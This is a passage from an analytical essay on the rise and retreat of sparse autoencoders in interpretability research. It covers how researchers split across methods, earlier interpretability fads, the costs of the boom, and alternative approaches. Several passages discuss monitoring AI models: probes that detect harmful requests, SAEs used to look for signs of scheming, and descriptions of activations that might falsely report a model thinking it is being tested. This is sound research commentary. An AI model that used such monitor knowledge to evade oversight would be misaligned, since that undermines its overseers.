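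Standards of comparison improved too. Nanda co-wrote both the December 2025 paper in which SAEs beat language models at comparing texts and the February 2026 paper in which the two tied. Two years earlier, SAE researchers had rarely tested their successes against a strong alternative. The comparisons also produced a practical result. Smith and colleagues were surprised by how well linear probes detected harmful requests, and expected the probes to be useful for cheap monitoring of the most advanced models. Researchers could have learned this without SAEs, but this team ran the test because it was trying to justify them.

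Researchers also know much more about how sparse dictionaries fail. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) cites a literature that barely existed in 2023, including studies of feature absorption, of SAEs that learn different features from the same data, and of the errors that result from allowing the wrong number of active latents. Much of this should carry over to transcoders and crosscoders, whose training also rewards sparsity. Like an SAE, a transcoder can absorb the fact that "elephant" starts with E into a latent for elephants, and an attribution graph would then be missing an arrow.

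### Are SAEs better for discovery than for action?

Peng and colleagues claim that SAEs suit unknown concepts better than known ones. The idea predates the poor results of early 2025, so it was not invented to excuse them. In June 2024, *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* had already pointed out that SAEs can discover concepts without the labels that linear probes need.

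There is also good reason to expect SAE latents to be more useful for suggesting hypotheses than for detection. Researchers can test a hypothesis without relying on the latent that suggested it, whereas every mistake a latent makes as a detector ends up in the result. A quarter of the SAE hypotheses about headlines, reviews and speeches failed their test, and the only loss was the effort of testing them. A detector that missed a quarter of harmful requests would be of no use when a nearly perfect probe was available.

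*Sparse Autoencoders are Topic Models* (2025) gives a mathematical version of the same idea by showing that, under some simplifying assumptions, an SAE with a fixed number of active latents does the same calculation as a topic model, a standard tool for finding the themes in a collection of texts. People use topic models to get an overview of a collection and don't expect them to detect harmful requests reliably.

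Whether researchers have suitable labels may matter more than whether they already know the concept they are studying. In 2024 Marks and colleagues used SAE latents to stop a classifier of short biographies from relying on gender. Gender was a known concept, but they did not need labelled examples that isolated it, because a person could read the latents' descriptions and switch off the relevant ones. Linear probes would have needed those examples. Other researchers then found that deleting gendered words from the biographies also worked well. Marks concedes that the task was easier than he had thought, but maintains that SAEs could help in harder cases where no list of words would be enough.

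More seriously, evidence that SAEs are better at discovery than at detection or steering is easily mistaken for evidence that they are better at discovery than other methods. The best evidence that they can beat other methods is still the study of headlines and speeches led by Peng and Movva, who also led the defence of SAEs for discovery. When other researchers compared SAEs with semantic search or with a language model that read the texts, the SAEs usually tied or lost.

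The alternatives are also improving quickly. Movva and colleagues' baselines used GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and newer models can read more text at once and reason about it better. SAEs may remain cheaper for analyzing hundreds of thousands of texts, because they don't require querying a language model about each one. They may also be hard to replace when the interesting fact is in the model's activations but never appears in its answers, as with the planned rhyme, though activation oracles are now an alternative there too.

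## How many researchers should work on one method?

SAE research produced some useful discoveries and tools, but fewer researchers might have been enough to produce them. The fiftieth researcher on a method usually adds less than the fifth, and at some point a newcomer would help the field more by working on a less promising method. Philosophers of science have built simple models to work out where that point is.

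### Splitting a field between two methods

In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, Kitcher (1990) imagines chemists who want to know the structure of an important molecule. They can study X-ray photographs or build models by guesswork. Everyone agrees that the photographs are more likely to work, so every chemist uses them. They still haven't found the structure, because only model-building would have worked.

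Suppose a field has 100 researchers, and that n people working on a method give it this chance of success:

a(1 − e^(−0.05n))

Here a is the chance the method would have with unlimited staff. Let it be 0.6 for the better method and 0.3 for the weaker one. The first ten people on the better method raise its chance from zero to 0.24, while the last ten of 100 add less than 0.003. If the two methods succeed or fail independently, the field's prospects depend on the split as follows:

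| People on better method | People on weaker method | Better method succeeds | Weaker method succeeds | At least one succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.60 |
| 90 | 10 | 0.59 | 0.12 | 0.64 |
| 80 | 20 | 0.59 | 0.19 | 0.67 |
| 60 | 40 | 0.57 | 0.26 | 0.68 |
| 50 | 50 | 0.55 | 0.28 | 0.67 |

The best split is about 63 to 37, but 60 to 40 is almost as good. More than half of the possible gain comes from moving the first ten people to the less popular method, so having a few dissenters matters much more for a field than having an even balance.

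Splitting helps less if the methods are likely to fail together. SAEs, linear probes and many causal methods all look for concepts as directions in a model's activations, so all three could fail if that idea is wrong. Kitcher instead assumes, for simplicity, that at most one method can work. The chance that one of the two methods succeeds is then the sum of their separate chances, which is 0.83 for the 60/40 split.

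On Kitcher's assumption, a field should start to divide once 0.05N exceeds ln(a₁/a₂), where N is the number of researchers and a₁ and a₂ are the values of a for the better and weaker methods. If the better method is twice as promising, the field should divide once it has 14 people, and a field of 50 should put 18 of them on the weaker method. If the better method is ten times as promising, the field should divide at 47 people, and a field of 50 should put two on the weaker method. Fifty is about the number of full-time positions Anthropic counted in April 2024. The rate of 0.05 is invented, and nobody knows the true one, but even a strong belief in SAEs would have left room for a few people to work on something else.

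The advice can reverse if a method needs a critical mass of researchers. If the weaker method achieves nothing with fewer than 50 people, a 60/40 split wastes the 40 people working on it and gives 0.57, which is worse than putting everyone on the better method. An even split would still give 0.67. But if the weaker method needed 75 people or more, no split would beat full concentration. In Kitcher's smoother version, a method with a fraction x of the people it can use has 3x² − 2x³ of its full chance. A tenth of the people gives less than 3% of the full chance, and half gives 50%.

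This is a good reason for Anthropic to have had a large SAE team, since scaling SAEs up took many people and a lot of computing power, but it is a weaker reason for almost everyone else to have worked on them. Potts's group built AxBench with few resources, and Chaudhary and Geiger, working as a pair, tested public SAEs. Work like this is on the steep part of the first curve, where a few people make a large difference.

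### Prizes, credit and rival theories

Kitcher's chemists would have done better as a group if each had cared more about winning a prize for finding the answer. Suppose everyone working on a successful method is equally likely to win. With all 100 people on the better method, each has a 0.6% chance of winning. Someone who switches to the weaker method has a 1.5% chance, because nobody else is working on it. If we ignore cases in which both methods succeed, people keep switching until the split is 72 to 28, and the field's chance of success rises to 0.68.

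A method that needs a critical mass of researchers may not attract any, because the first person to switch to it would have almost no chance of succeeding alone. Kitcher suggests that laboratory directors can help, since a director who changes course takes a group of students along. Mentors in AI safety have similar power. Nanda, who took ten MATS scholars in one winter, could have started a new line of research with them, though his mentoring had also helped to crowd the existing one.

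Strevens (2003), in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, uses this kind of reasoning to explain why scientists give so much credit to whoever is first. He argues that the priority rule distributes researchers efficiently across research programmes, especially where a second success adds little to the first. Romero (2017), in *Novelty versus Replicability*, objects that Strevens assumes findings hold up, and that the rule discourages people from checking them. This objection applies strongly to SAEs, where several of the most informative studies re-examined earlier work, including Jørgensen and Hansen's partial rebuttal of AxBench and Kempf and colleagues' reply on comparing models.

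The penalty for coming second is also smaller than the prize example assumes. Hill and Stein examined more than 1,600 races to publish results in structural biology between 1999 and 2017 (described in Kellogg Insight, 2025). Papers that came second received 21% fewer citations over the next five years and were almost 20% less likely to appear in a top-ten journal, but they were only 2.6% less likely to be published. If researchers who come second still get most of the credit, they have much less reason to leave a crowded topic.

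Crowding may have hurt SAE researchers even less, because many groups can each publish a new SAE design, while only one can be first to determine a given protein's structure. Prizes and priority rules do little to reduce crowding when every group can be first at something. The eight designs that Kantamneni and colleagues compared all came out within about 14 months, and the later ones were hardly better for probing.

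Kitcher treats rival theories separately from rival methods, because years of work on a false theory may be wasted. Suppose one theory has a 60% chance of being true and its only rival has a 40% chance. Let u be the value of everyone working on the true theory. Kitcher counts everyone working on the false one as an equal loss, −u. Putting everyone on the more probable theory then has an expected value of 0.6u − 0.4u, or 0.2u.

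Dividing the field is worth pv, where p is the chance that the true theory overcomes its current problems and v is the value of settling the question that way. If p is 0.5 and v is 0.7u, dividing is worth 0.35u, so the field should divide. But if concentrating on the false theory is worth 0 rather than −u, concentration is worth 0.6u and the field should not divide. The case against the boom is therefore weaker if even failed SAE research trained people and produced tools that others later used.

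These models all assume that everyone can recognise a correct answer when a method produces one. That assumption fits interpretability badly, because SAE researchers had no agreed way to recognise a correct answer. A rival method might have succeeded in 2024 without many people noticing, so a few more people designing tests could have been more useful than the same number developing rival methods.

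### When hearing less helps

The philosopher Kevin Zollman published models in 2007 and 2010 in which researchers were more reliable when they heard less about one another's results. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) explains the idea with doctors choosing between two drugs. The old drug works 50% of the time. The new one works 50.1% of the time, but the doctors know only that its rate is either 50.1% or 49.9%. In each round, the doctors each give whichever drug they think is better to 1,000 patients, share the results with some colleagues, and update their beliefs by Bayes's rule.

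With rates this close, the new drug will help fewer than 500 patients in about 46% of batches, even though it is better. If every doctor hears about a run of unlucky batches, they may all go back to the old drug. Nobody then collects more data on the new one, so the mistake becomes permanent. If each doctor hears only from two neighbours in a ring, someone is more likely to keep trying the new drug until the results improve. Unlike an informational cascade, this kind of mistaken consensus can happen even when people share all their evidence.

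Rosenstock and colleagues reran the model with a wider range of values, at least 10,000 times for each setting. With ten doctors, the ring's advantage fell below two percentage points when the new drug worked 51% of the time, and it vanished at 52.5%. Larger groups also gained less from the ring. With 100 doctors and the original rates, the ring always found the better drug, while the fully connected group found it 99.12% of the time. But the ring took 1,977 rounds on average, compared with 20 for the connected group. Hearing from fewer colleagues helps only if the community is small, each batch of data is small, and the options are nearly equal.

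In *Beliefs and Social Networks*, Zollman (2025) now similarly concludes that diversity matters for hard problems but brings little benefit on easy ones. He adds that limiting communication delays agreement and can split a community into camps. He also describes exploration as a public good, because the person who tries the less promising option bears the burden while everyone benefits from the result. People left to themselves may therefore explore too little.

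Some experiments do find that groups can do better when their members hear less from each other. *Impact of network structure on collective learning* (Brackbill and Centola, 2020) reports 16 competitions in which data scientists tried to improve statistical models. Groups whose networks passed on information less efficiently consistently found better solutions. But the data scientists were searching for a good solution among many possible ones, which is more like designing an SAE than like finding out whether an SAE can beat a linear probe.

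More communication would probably have helped with the comparisons between SAEs and simple methods. Prompting beat SAEs at steering by more than fivefold on AxBench, so nobody needed thousands of trials to see the difference, but few people had run such comparisons or published their failures. It is much harder to tell which approach to interpretability will matter most in ten years, and premature agreement on that question is a real danger. Rosenstock and colleagues recommend other remedies for hard cases. Some people can keep working on the option that looks worse, and a field can set a standard for how much evidence it needs before it accepts or drops a theory. Both remedies let everyone keep reading each other's results.

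In Zollman's model, the lasting damage happens when people abandon an option, so the model is more relevant to the retreat from SAEs than to the boom. Kitcher gives the historical example of continental drift. In the 1920s and 1930s, geophysicists seemed to have shown that no available force could move a continent, yet Alexander du Toit and a few other geologists kept developing the theory, which later turned out to be broadly right. Researchers were still publishing new studies of SAEs in late 2026, so work on the method does not yet depend on a few holdouts.

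### Crowding in other sciences

Evidence from larger fields suggests that scientists often stay too close to what others have already studied. In *Choosing experiments to accelerate collective discovery*, Rzhetsky, Foster and colleagues (2015) analysed millions of biomedical articles published over 30 years. They treated knowledge as a network of connected molecules and each experiment as an attempt to uncover part of it. Scientists mostly explored around molecules that were already central. Rzhetsky and colleagues think this probably helps careers but slows discovery, especially in mature fields, where the easy connections near the centre have presumably been found.

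Drug research shows a similar pattern. *The clinical trials puzzle* models how researchers choose the proteins that drugs act on, and assumes they prefer proteins that others have already tested. The model matches the real distribution of drugs only when it includes this preference. Researchers in the model then test an average of just 21 new proteins a year, and 175 drugs, or 17% of the total, target a single protein.

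Early SAE researchers were unlike biologists who choose a famous molecule, because in 2023 hardly anyone had studied SAEs on language models. The comparison fit better by late 2024, because Gemma Scope and Neuronpedia made it easiest to study the models and latents that others were already studying, much as established laboratory methods make a well-known protein easier to study.

The number of papers in a field may itself make it harder for new ideas to spread. Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, examined 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects. They call a paper disruptive if later papers tend to cite it without also citing the work it drew on. These are their estimates for fields of two sizes:

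| Measure | 1,000 papers a year | 100,000 papers a year |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between the top-50 citation ranking in one year and the next | 0.25 | 0.74 |
| Median time for a successful paper to join the most-cited 0.1% | 9 years | Less than 1 year |
| Share of new papers that are more disruptive than not | 49% | 13% |
| Share of new papers among the most disruptive 5% | 8.8% | 0.6% |

Chu and Evans suggest that overloaded readers make sense of new work by relating it to papers they already know, so writers learn to present their ideas in relation to those papers. They found that field size had effects even after accounting for the passage of time, but they could not rule out other causes.

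Mechanistic interpretability is far too small for this to explain much. Khanbayov and Kurban counted 100 papers on it at five big conferences in 2025, a tenth of the smaller size in the table. The number of papers in machine learning as a whole could still have overloaded readers, who may have found a paper about SAEs easier to relate to work they knew than one about an unfamiliar method. But SAE papers did no better with reviewers at ICLR, so any such advantage must have been small or come after review.

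James Evans, who worked on both the biomedical and the citation studies, has proposed ways to encourage riskier work. In UChicago Medicine's *Scientific research is conservative but could be accelerated, analysis finds* (2015), he suggests rewarding whole groups, as Bell Labs did, or funding people independently of their projects so that they can balance safe and risky work. A student on a ten-week project cannot do this because they have only one project, but someone with five years of funding could have spent one of those years on an unfashionable method.

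### What the boom cost

Nobody recorded how much time researchers spent on SAEs, so the total can only be estimated within a wide range. Applying the 19% share from Rigg's list of conference submissions to Anthropic's 50 full-time positions gives a low estimate of between nine and ten people, or about 14 person-years over the 18 months of the boom. The high estimate is 150 person-years, assuming that the upper figure in the online review of AI safety research, 100 full-time equivalents, held throughout.

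The low figure leaves out students and independent researchers, and SAEs probably had a larger share of full-time positions than of submissions to a general conference. The high figure includes related methods and comes from after the boom, when the field had grown. For comparison, the roughly 500 technical AI safety researchers whom MATS counted would have worked 750 person-years in the same period. The SAE boom would have taken the equivalent of 2% to 20% of that, although some SAE researchers were not working on safety.

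In winter 2023–24, AI Safety Support offered grants of $4,800 a month to scholars who completed the MATS programme. At that rate, the labour would have cost between $0.8 million and $8.6 million. Companies pay experienced researchers far more, so the true cost is probably higher for any given number of person-years.

The best public estimate of computing costs is the one Potts made for Gemma Scope. Google DeepMind reported that training these SAEs took more than 20% of the computation used for GPT-3, a large language model from 2020. Potts works out the cost in three steps:

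1. GPT-3 took 3.14 × 10²³ operations, and 20% of that is about 6.3 × 10²².
2. A suitable chip running at half its top speed performs about 10¹⁴ operations per second, so the job takes 6.3 × 10⁸ chip-seconds, or 175,000 chip-hours.
3. Renting such a chip costs between $1.20 and $2.00 an hour, which gives $210,000–350,000.

Potts warns that the chips may have run more slowly than this, because he thinks the team used more precise arithmetic than he assumed. The estimate also leaves out running the Gemma models to produce activations and storing those activations. It covers only one collection from one company, and Anthropic and OpenAI trained SAEs on much larger models.

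Even so, people probably cost more than training Gemma Scope did. They are also harder to replace than chips, because a company can rent more chips, but very few people in 2024 knew how to do this research. The field could probably most easily have saved the time that skilled people spent on small improvements in reconstruction. Half of the 2024 studies in Lamsiyah and colleagues' survey were mainly about SAE design or general methods for studying latents. If half of all the effort went into such work, it took between 7 and 75 person-years. Some of that was worthwhile, including the work on dead latents and feature absorption.

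### Which alternatives were short of people

Linear probes needed only a few more researchers. The method was old and took little compute, and Kantamneni and colleagues covered a wide range of tasks in a single careful study. In early 2024, the field lacked people to run that kind of comparison. By the reasoning in the worked example, two or three small teams would have contributed much more by doing so than by joining the dozens of people already improving SAEs.

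Causal methods would have benefited from more researchers. In these methods, a researcher changes part of a model's activation and checks whether the answer changes as predicted. Suppose a model computes that 2 × (3 + 5) is 16, and the researcher suspects that one part of an activation stores the sum in brackets. The researcher runs the model on 3 × (2 + 1), copies that part of the activation, and inserts it into the first run. If the guess is right, the model now computes 2 × 3 and answers 6.

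In distributed alignment search, a method that Potts's group helped to develop, training finds the part to copy. Let b be the activation in the first run, s the activation in the second, and R a matrix whose rows are directions of length 1 at right angles to one another. The new activation is

b + Rᵀ(Rs − Rb)

This replaces b's components along the chosen directions with those of s and leaves the rest of b unchanged. For example, if b = (2, 5), s = (7, 1) and the only chosen direction is (1, 0), the result is (7, 5). Training adjusts R until these swaps change the model's answers as predicted.

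By February 2024, Huang and colleagues' supervised method had beaten an SAE on their causal editing test, which was evidence that this approach deserved attention. But more people would not have solved all its problems. It needs closely matched pairs of prompts, which are slow to write and can favour the hypothesis under test. Potts also admits that a powerful enough search can find apparently meaningful structure in a random network. He thinks the best defence is to check whether a finding carries over to new cases. Extra researchers would be useful for that checking.

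The case is hardest to judge for methods that start from a network's weights. Weights determine what a model would do on any input, whereas an SAE learns only from the activations that its training texts produce. Lee Sharkey and Dan Braun, two of the three people behind Conjecture's 2022 report on SAEs, later worked on ways to break weights down into simpler parts. In 2024 this was a small and speculative area without standard tools. It may have needed a critical mass of researchers. If so, a few extra students would have achieved little, but a team of ten with an experienced leader might have found out whether the idea worked.

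### What newcomers would otherwise have done

Kitcher holds the number of researchers fixed in his examples, but he points out that this is unrealistic. If SAEs attracted people who would not otherwise have worked on interpretability, the boom made the field larger as well as less varied. In the worked example, 100 people who all use the better method have a 0.60 chance of success. A field of 40 with the best possible split between methods has a 0.53 chance, and it would need about 55 people to reach 0.60. So if the excitement had brought in half of the 100, the field would have been more likely to succeed with all 100 on one method than with only the other 50, even if they were split in the best way.

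In winter 2023–24, MATS asked its scholars what they would most likely have done without the programme. About a quarter said they would have done AI safety research on their own, and 13% said they would have done it with a mentor. Another 21% would have worked at a technology company on something unrelated to alignment, and 13% would have taken classes. Without MATS, many of these people would therefore not have been working on causal methods or weights. But the survey does not show what they would have done without SAEs, because MATS would still have existed and its mentors would have given them other projects.

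MATS offered alternatives to SAE research. Its mentors that winter included Stephen Casper, who soon afterwards became a public critic of Anthropic's SAE work, and Andy Zou, who had led research on representation engineering. But MATS had too little money to admit as many people as its mentors wanted, and it accepted only 15% of 429 applicants. Admitting one more person to work on SAEs could therefore mean rejecting someone with a different interest, even if the person admitted would never have considered another method.

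The boom also took up mentors' time. When MATS asked its mentors about the downsides of taking on another scholar, 95% said it would slow their own projects. Some of that time would have gone to SAEs anyway, since several mentors were working on them. But mentors could have tested rival methods with much less preparation than their students needed, so losing an hour of a mentor's time probably set those methods back more than losing an hour of a newcomer's. MATS's plan to give interpretability a smaller share of its next cohort would have freed some mentor time for other subjects, though not necessarily for other kinds of interpretability.

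## Fashions before and after sparse autoencoders

Other interpretability methods had become popular quickly and then run into trouble before SAEs did. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes earlier waves of interest in saliency maps, attention weights and probing classifiers. Each faced a damaging test in 2018 or 2019, and all three are still used in some form.

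### Saliency maps

The simplest saliency maps highlight each pixel of an image according to its gradient, which is how much the score for a class such as "bird" would change if that pixel changed slightly. Researchers were making such maps by 2014, and later methods produced sharper-looking ones. People often judged the maps by eye, and a map of a bird photograph seemed good if it showed a bird.

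In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested whether the maps depended on what the network had learned. First they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, and compared the maps before and after. Then they trained networks on shuffled labels, which a network can only memorise, and compared their maps with those of networks trained on the correct labels. Plain gradient maps changed in both tests, as they should. Guided Backpropagation, a popular method that discards negative values while computing the gradient, produced nearly the same maps after the weights became random. Its maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines shapes without a neural network.

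A saliency map can look right even when the classifier's weights are random. One common method multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's value. Suppose an image has three pixels, (0, 0, 1), and a linear classifier gives them the weights (0.3, −0.5, 0.8). Its gradients are the weights, so the map is (0, 0, 0.8). With random weights of (−0.7, 0.2, −0.4), the map is (0, 0, −0.4). Both maps highlight only the third pixel because the other two are black. The sign has flipped, but a viewer who looks only at brightness would miss it.

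*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) challenges the verdict on Guided Backpropagation and reports that the test's outcome depends on the images and the task. Its experiments used pictures that contained more than one object, such as a digit and a shape, and trained one network to recognise the digit and another to recognise the shape. Guided Backpropagation highlighted the right object for each network and gave a visibly different map for a random network, so it passed. The test became routine. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), for example, applies it to the new method it proposes.

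### Attention weights

Many text models of the mid-2010s used attention, which gives each word a weight. If the words have activations h₁, h₂, h₃ and so on, and weights α₁, α₂, α₃ and so on, the model bases its answer on the weighted sum:

α₁h₁ + α₂h₂ + α₃h₃ + …

A heatmap of attention weights seemed to show which words were responsible for a model's answer. Researchers had made this claim since at least 2015, but Jain and Wallace said in *Attention is not Explanation* (2019) that they knew of no formal test of it. One of the two had earlier presented attention as an aid to interpretability.

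Jain and Wallace compared the attention weights with the gradients for each word. On sentences from film reviews, the Kendall coefficient between the two rankings averaged about 0.4 out of a possible 1. In a simpler model that did not mix information between words, it was about 0.7. They suspect that the mixing lowers the agreement. If each word's activation already contains information about the whole sentence, shifting weight from one word to another may change the model's output very little.

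Jain and Wallace also altered the attention weights directly. In one negative review, the model gave most weight to the word "waste". They found a very different set of weights, emphasizing "was", that produced the same score. Shuffling the weights at random typically changed that score by only 0.006.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found Jain and Wallace's comparison of attention with gradients convincing, but not their experiment with altered weights. Jain and Wallace had chosen new weights separately for each text, without showing that any trained model would produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention might offer one explanation among several. When they gave every word equal weight, the model did almost as well on two news-sorting tasks as it did with learned attention, so those tasks are poor tests of whether attention explains anything.

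In a further test, they used the attention weights to guide a simpler model that processed each word separately. They scored it from 0 to 1 on a measure that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. In identifying diabetes from hospital notes, it scored 0.75 with the original model's weights, 0.40 with equal weights, and 0.50 with weights from a model they had trained to make similar predictions with different attention. On a similar task for anaemia, however, the weights from the differently trained model did as well as the originals. Attention weights often contain information about which words matter, but a heatmap alone does not establish why the model gave its answer.

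Some researchers went back to saliency methods, an older approach. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) asks why anyone would use attention as an explanation when these methods exist, although Adebayo and colleagues had shown two years earlier that some of them were unreliable. In *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, Akula and Zhu (2022) studied whether attention helped people to trust and rely on models. They used only tasks on which attention agreed with other measures of importance, but still concluded that it could not serve as an explanation.

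### Probing classifiers

Probing peaked between 2016 and 2019, according to Barez and colleagues. Researchers trained classifiers on a language model's activations to test whether they contained information such as a word's part of speech or the length of the sentence. The classifiers were often very accurate, but a flexible enough classifier might learn the task on its own, so its accuracy might reveal little about the language model.

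Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this by making up a task with random answers. They gave each distinct word a random part of speech and kept it wherever the word appeared, so "dog" might be an adverb throughout. A probe can learn such labels only by memorising them word by word. Hewitt and Liang called the difference between its accuracy on the real and random labels its selectivity:

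| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 points |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 points |

The neural network gained a tenth of a point on the real task but was far better at memorising, so its accuracy was weaker evidence about the language model. Using selectivity instead of accuracy could also reverse a conclusion. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on the language model's first layer (97.2%) than on its second (96.6%), but they were more selective on the second (31.4 points) than on the first (26.0 points).

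Control tasks also have limits. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) introduced a probe that scored 74% on random labels, which made it look the least selective of those compared. Other tests in the paper suggested the opposite. The paper attributes this discrepancy to the assumption that a model's activations cannot contain anything useful for a random task.

Linear probes survived this episode fairly well and did even better once researchers wanted them for a different purpose. A linguist who uses a probe as evidence of what a model represents has to rule out memorisation, but a company that wants to catch harmful requests mainly needs the probe to work on new requests, which it can check directly. By 2025, linear probes, which Hewitt and Liang had taught people to interpret cautiously, were the baseline that beat SAEs.

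Researchers who use probes as evidence still run such controls. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning would still yield a correct answer when transferred to another run. Activations from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe might have done well just by detecting position. To control for this, the researchers shuffled the labels among activations at the same position and trained control probes on the shuffled labels. All 50 main probes beat their controls, by an average of 0.28 AUROC on one model and 0.26 on the other.

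### Did the field get faster at testing?

The table dates each method from early work that these papers and the survey cite, and dates SAEs from Anthropic's first study:

| Method | Early work | Damaging tests | Time between | Random controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency maps | 2014 | October 2018 | About 4 years | Random weights, shuffled labels |
| Attention weights | 2015 | February 2019 | About 4 years | Shuffled attention weights |
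| Probing classifiers | 2015 | September 2019 | About 4 years | Random labels |
| SAEs | October 2023 | January–March 2025 | 15–18 months | Random networks in 2025, partly random SAEs in 2026 |

By these dates, the tests of SAEs took about a third as long to appear. Counting from Conjecture's December 2022 report gives a little over two years, which is still faster. Counting from the 2017 work on word vectors would reverse the conclusion, but hardly anyone was using SAEs on language models then.

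The field was slower to apply what it already knew about random controls. Anthropic's 2023 check against a random network covered only a one-layer model, and the comparison on much larger networks came in 2025. Korznikov and colleagues published their partly random SAEs in February 2026, more than seven years after the saliency tests had shown how useful such checks could be.

Random controls also played a smaller part in the retreat from SAEs than in the earlier disputes. Researchers moved away from SAEs mainly because simpler methods did better on practical tasks. This may help to explain why they left so quickly. When an SAE loses to a linear probe, researchers can use the probe instead, whereas a failed random control shows only that a score is poor evidence.

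In all four cases, other researchers later challenged or qualified the damaging result. The reply on attention came after six months, the one on saliency after three years, and the partial rebuttal of AxBench after 16 months. The survival of the three earlier methods is weak evidence that SAEs will also survive in a narrower role. Those methods are well known partly because people still use them, and methods that disappeared completely are easier to overlook.

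### Where researchers went after March 2025

Nobody has counted how many people stopped working on SAEs or what they did next. Even the size of the field is uncertain. Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* (2025) gives a guess of fewer than 150 full-time interpretability researchers worldwide, while Wiblin wrote in the introduction to his interview with Nanda that mechanistic interpretability had grown from a handful of people to hundreds in five years. Both figures may be right if Wiblin included students and part-time researchers.

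The published literature shows no collapse in SAE research. Lamsiyah and colleagues' survey includes more SAE studies from 2026 than from 2025, although its totals do not measure growth. Barez and colleagues' November 2026 survey gives about 15 pages to SAEs, transcoders and crosscoders, five to probing classifiers and three to comparing models. Surveys lag behind researchers' choices, but these counts suggest that a few leading groups changed direction more sharply than the field did.

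Garriga-Alonso describes two of those moves. Google DeepMind's team turned to probes, and Lee Sharkey's group gave up on SAEs for theoretical reasons and began decomposing weights.

Besides its work on probes, Google DeepMind's team supervised a MATS project by Constantin Venhoff and Iván Arcuschin that compared a reasoning model, which writes out long chains of thought before answering, with the base model it was trained from. They measured how much the two models' predictions differed at each token. The large differences were mostly at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait", where the reasoning model reconsiders its approach. The base model was also fairly good at reconsidering when it continued from "Wait", so training might have mainly taught the reasoning model when to backtrack. To test this, they let the base model write and used the reasoning model only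 to decide when to steer it towards backtracking. This combination recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance without an SAE.

Google DeepMind recommends such work partly because fewer people have done it, and thinks a researcher can have a large impact much more easily by studying reasoning models than by working on SAEs. But in the same post the team said it was still excited about using SAEs to look for evidence that a model is scheming, and three weeks later it announced Gemma Scope 2, the successor to its SAE collection.

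#### Decomposing weights

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, explain the approach that Sharkey's group, now at Goodfire, adopted. They want to describe the computation in terms of the network's own weights, where a transcoder substitutes a different and simpler function. They write each weight matrix W as a sum of very simple pieces:

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + …

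Each piece measures how far an activation x points along one direction, v, and adds that much of another direction, u. Suppose there are two pieces, with v₁ = (1, 0), u₁ = (2, 0), v₂ = (0, 1) and u₂ = (0, 3). For the activation (1, 0), the first piece contributes (2, 0) and the second contributes nothing, so deleting the second would not change the result. Researchers train the pieces so that each input needs only a few of them. The training procedure then removes the others, wholly or partly, in combinations chosen to disrupt the output as much as possible. If the output stays about the same, those pieces were probably irrelevant to that input.

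The method worked on a language model with 67 million parameters, about the size of the Pythia model that Cunningham and colleagues tried SAEs on in 2023. Bushnaq and colleagues report a better trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction than with transcoders, and comparable interpretability. Google DeepMind's team regrets relying on that trade-off in 2024. The harmful deletions are a stricter test. Bushnaq and colleagues also used their understanding of the weights to edit how the model predicts emotions, but they call this a proof of concept.

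By September 2026 the idea had spread beyond Goodfire. In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) applied a related method to Qwen-3-8B, a model more than 100 times larger. They note that many decompositions can fit the same weights, much as Potts complained that different SAEs can fit the same activations. To address this, they tie each piece to the activation features it reads or writes. Decomposing weights may therefore avoid some of the problems of SAEs but still leave open which decomposition is right.

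#### Anthropic's sparse methods

Anthropic kept working with sparse dictionaries, in the form of transcoders and crosscoders. In his song, Potts mocks this as a change of name: "So they transcode the game, it's the same." He admits in his notes that the line is not really fair, because an SAE sparsely approximates a representation and a transcoder sparsely approximates a computation. He still thinks both rely on the assumption that a sparse version of a model can be faithful enough to explain it.

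Google DeepMind found that transcoders and crosscoders had strengths and weaknesses similar to those of SAEs, which supports Potts's broader point. Anyone who doubts SAEs because their dictionaries leave out too much has the same reason to doubt these methods.

#### Describing activations in words

Activation oracles and the natural language autoencoders that Anthropic announced in May 2026 describe activations in ordinary language instead of using a dictionary. A user can read the description without first inspecting thousands of latents.

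But a fluent description may be false. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a 2026 blog post by yogesh, points to two limitations that Anthropic itself reported. Nobody can tell which part of an activation led to which part of the description, and the describing model may add things that the activation does not contain. A safety team might then read that a model was thinking about being tested when it was not.

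Barez and colleagues recommend a check for models that explain themselves, and it would also work for models that describe activations. If a description names a concept as the reason for an answer, removing that concept from the activation should change the answer. Researchers could also adapt the controls of 2018 and 2019 by giving the describing model activations from a random network, or from the wrong text, and seeing whether its descriptions remain just as specific and plausible.

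### Is pragmatic interpretability the next fashion?

Google DeepMind's post of December 2025 called on others to join its pragmatic approach, and closed by looking forward to a time when the team would no longer consider it neglected. Some of the channels that spread SAEs could spread this approach too. A prominent team promotes it, and three of the worked examples in the post are MATS projects that the team supervised. Simple methods also need less computing power, so outsiders can adopt them easily.

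By May 2026 yogesh was "seeing more of" this view and worried about its effects. In the post, yogesh distinguishes understanding a model from improving a chosen measure, such as how often a monitor catches deception, and argues that researchers will stop pursuing understanding for its own sake if they drop every project that loses to a simpler method. The pragmatic approach counts a correct prediction about a model's behaviour as success, but a project that reveals something true without suggesting such a prediction would probably end early.

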